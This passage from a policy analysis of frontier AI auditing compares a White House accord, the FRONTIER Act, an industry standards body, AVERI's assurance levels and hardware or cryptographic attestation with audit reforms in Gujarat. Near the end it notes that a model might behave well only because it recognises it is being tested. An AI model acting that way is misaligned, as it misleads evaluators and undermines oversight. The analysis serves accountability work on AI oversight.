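None of this is law, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only a start.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no date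 for completing an audit.

So the auditors will start up to a month before they have minimum standards to apply. They could spend that time learning how the company works. But if they help write the standards, they will later be judging their own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about firms that help design the controls they later assess, and also objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business if developers had to hire accredited firms. But news reports of the accord's terms support the criticism.

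Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications and disclosure won't be enough. Auditors there were already qualified and certified, but they still filed false reports when the plants chose and paid them.

Under the accord, each developer picks its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The reported terms don't specify what the auditor may see, and they require that the findings go to the board committee but not that they be published. A company could therefore comply by hiring a lenient firm to examine a few minor controls. Anthropic and OpenAI may not need to hire anyone new, since both already use outside evaluators.

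### Bills that would require audits

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would require the leading developers to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, which helped make it unpopular with labour unions and consumer advocates.

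In July, a bipartisan group of House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an independent compliance audit every year (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The framework would have to meet minimum requirements, so a developer couldn't make the audit easy to pass just by promising very little. California's law doesn't require such an audit or set comparable minimum requirements.

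OpenAI has endorsed the bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The effect of any such law would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues point out that in most audit markets, the audited company does both. A law that only requires an "independent" auditor would probably not change this. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and the regulator thought them so unreliable that it hardly read them.

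### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Not every developer likes the idea, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

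The companies took FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms, as their model. But FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The AI body would have no government oversight, and its founders haven't set out any enforcement powers. They also haven't publicly settled who would choose or pay the auditors it certifies, what those auditors could see, or what they could publish.

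Besides certifying auditors, the body could collect fees from its members and assign an auditor to each. No developer would then pay its own auditor directly, which could fix the problem that Gujarat had. However, the developers would control the body, and they might be reluctant to fund it if it regularly embarrassed them.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal, and comes from a group led by the research institute AVERI. Under it, auditors would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and would examine whole companies as well as individual models. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

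They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit can establish.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | When |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly findings about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Now, as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A fuller view of risks across the company, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
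| AAL-3 | More of the same, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. An audit at that level is still partly self-attestation, because a false statement by the company can end up in the auditor's report. The labels are useful because they would stop a company from presenting such an audit as proof that it told the truth.

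The higher the level, the more access auditors would get, potentially including the insides of models, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A few members of the team could read very sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding remained valid, and the finding would lapse if those conditions changed, for instance because the company had released a more capable model.

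Brundage and colleagues are less definite about money. Under their proposal, the developer could still hire the auditor, but standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop around for a lenient one. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't settle on one, although payment was one of the main things Duflo and colleagues changed.

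Brundage and colleagues propose something like Gujarat's repeat measurements. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they want the government to approve its standards. They also want funding for independent checks on the quality of audits.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would gain work and influence if developers adopted the proposal. Their views on how much access auditors need are informed but not disinterested.

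### Could AI audits copy Gujarat's?

| | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Pollution in three seasons | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The same, with a fifth of readings measured again | Plant and regulator |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Whether internal controls work | A board committee |
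| FRONTIER Act | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Compliance with the developer's framework and the act | The developer; publication rules would depend on the final law |
| AVERI's proposal | Possibly the developer, on standard terms | Unsettled | The whole company's safety and security | Board in full, public in summary |

Neither the accord nor AVERI's proposal takes both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the developer. A system that did so wouldn't be hard to design. Large developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and an agency could assign the auditors and set their fees.

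This would be harder to do for frontier models than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of certified audit firms did similar measurements. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model, and they have different skills. A randomly assigned team might spend most of its contract learning how the developer's systems work. Developers would also object to giving their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen, particularly one that worked for a rival.

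Repeat checks look easier. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same saved model, or reread a random sample of the same transcripts, without telling the first team which ones. This would work well for claims such as "the monitor covered this training run", but less well for judgements about overall risk, on which two honest experts may disagree. Bonuses for accuracy have the same limitation, because whoever pays them must first know the right answer.

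Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the expertise, and no reason to be lenient unless they expect leniency in return, but they do have a reason to exaggerate faults. Deep access would also expose trade secrets. The idea seems most useful for narrow tests with clear results.

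Somebody also has to act on what independent auditors find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the faults that testers find. The Gujarat results support this. The regulator there often issued penalties and could have a plant's electricity cut off, and it punished plants most harshly when their readings were far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up the most. No official has a comparable power under the White House accord.

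### What secure hardware and cryptography can prove

Computer scientists have developed methods, known as technical attestation, to prove that a particular model produced a particular score on a particular test. A reader may eventually be able to accept this kind of claim without trusting either the developer or an auditor.

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that a company can change a model without changing its name, so an outsider can't confirm that the model in a system card is the one on sale. Tang, who has worked on Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, wrote the proposal after SpaceXAI asked for help publishing its recommendation software.

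In a simple version that uses secure hardware, attestation works like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the model's files. If anyone changes even one number in those files, the fingerprint no longer matches.
2. The tester does the same for the test questions and the grading program.
3. The developer loads the model and the test into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter.
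4. The processor runs the test and signs a record of the fingerprints and the score, using a secret key that is unique to the chip.
5. A reader uses the chip maker's public records to check the signature, then compares the fingerprints with the published ones.

Two research designs, Laminator and Attestable Audits, use hardware that signs a record of a model's test results. If the model scored 62%, the developer can't change the record to 42% without invalidating the signature. Laminator applies this to the kinds of facts developers put in model cards, so a card could include proof of the test results it reports.

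A zero-knowledge proof can use mathematics instead of a sealed chip to show that the model with a given fingerprint produced certain answers, without revealing the model. The reader doesn't have to trust the chip maker, but producing such proofs for a very large model takes an enormous amount of computing. Tang also suggests depositing a copy of the model with a third party and releasing it on a schedule agreed in advance, for example once public models are more capable than it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then repeat the original test.

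Attestation would make some false statements in system cards very hard to get away with, but it can't show that the test was good. A genuine score may come from easy questions, or from questions the model saw in training. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. A signed record also can't show whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

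A valid signature also doesn't prevent selective reporting. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, it can expect to report a score of about 58%. To prevent this, the developer would have to register the test in advance and publish every run, just as clinical trial teams are supposed to report the outcomes they registered.

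Finally, the published fingerprint has to match the model that customers use. Many safety claims also don't concern a model's test scores. A chip can sign the result of a hacking test but can't confirm that staff read the monitor's warnings or that the company's experts had enough time to object before the release.
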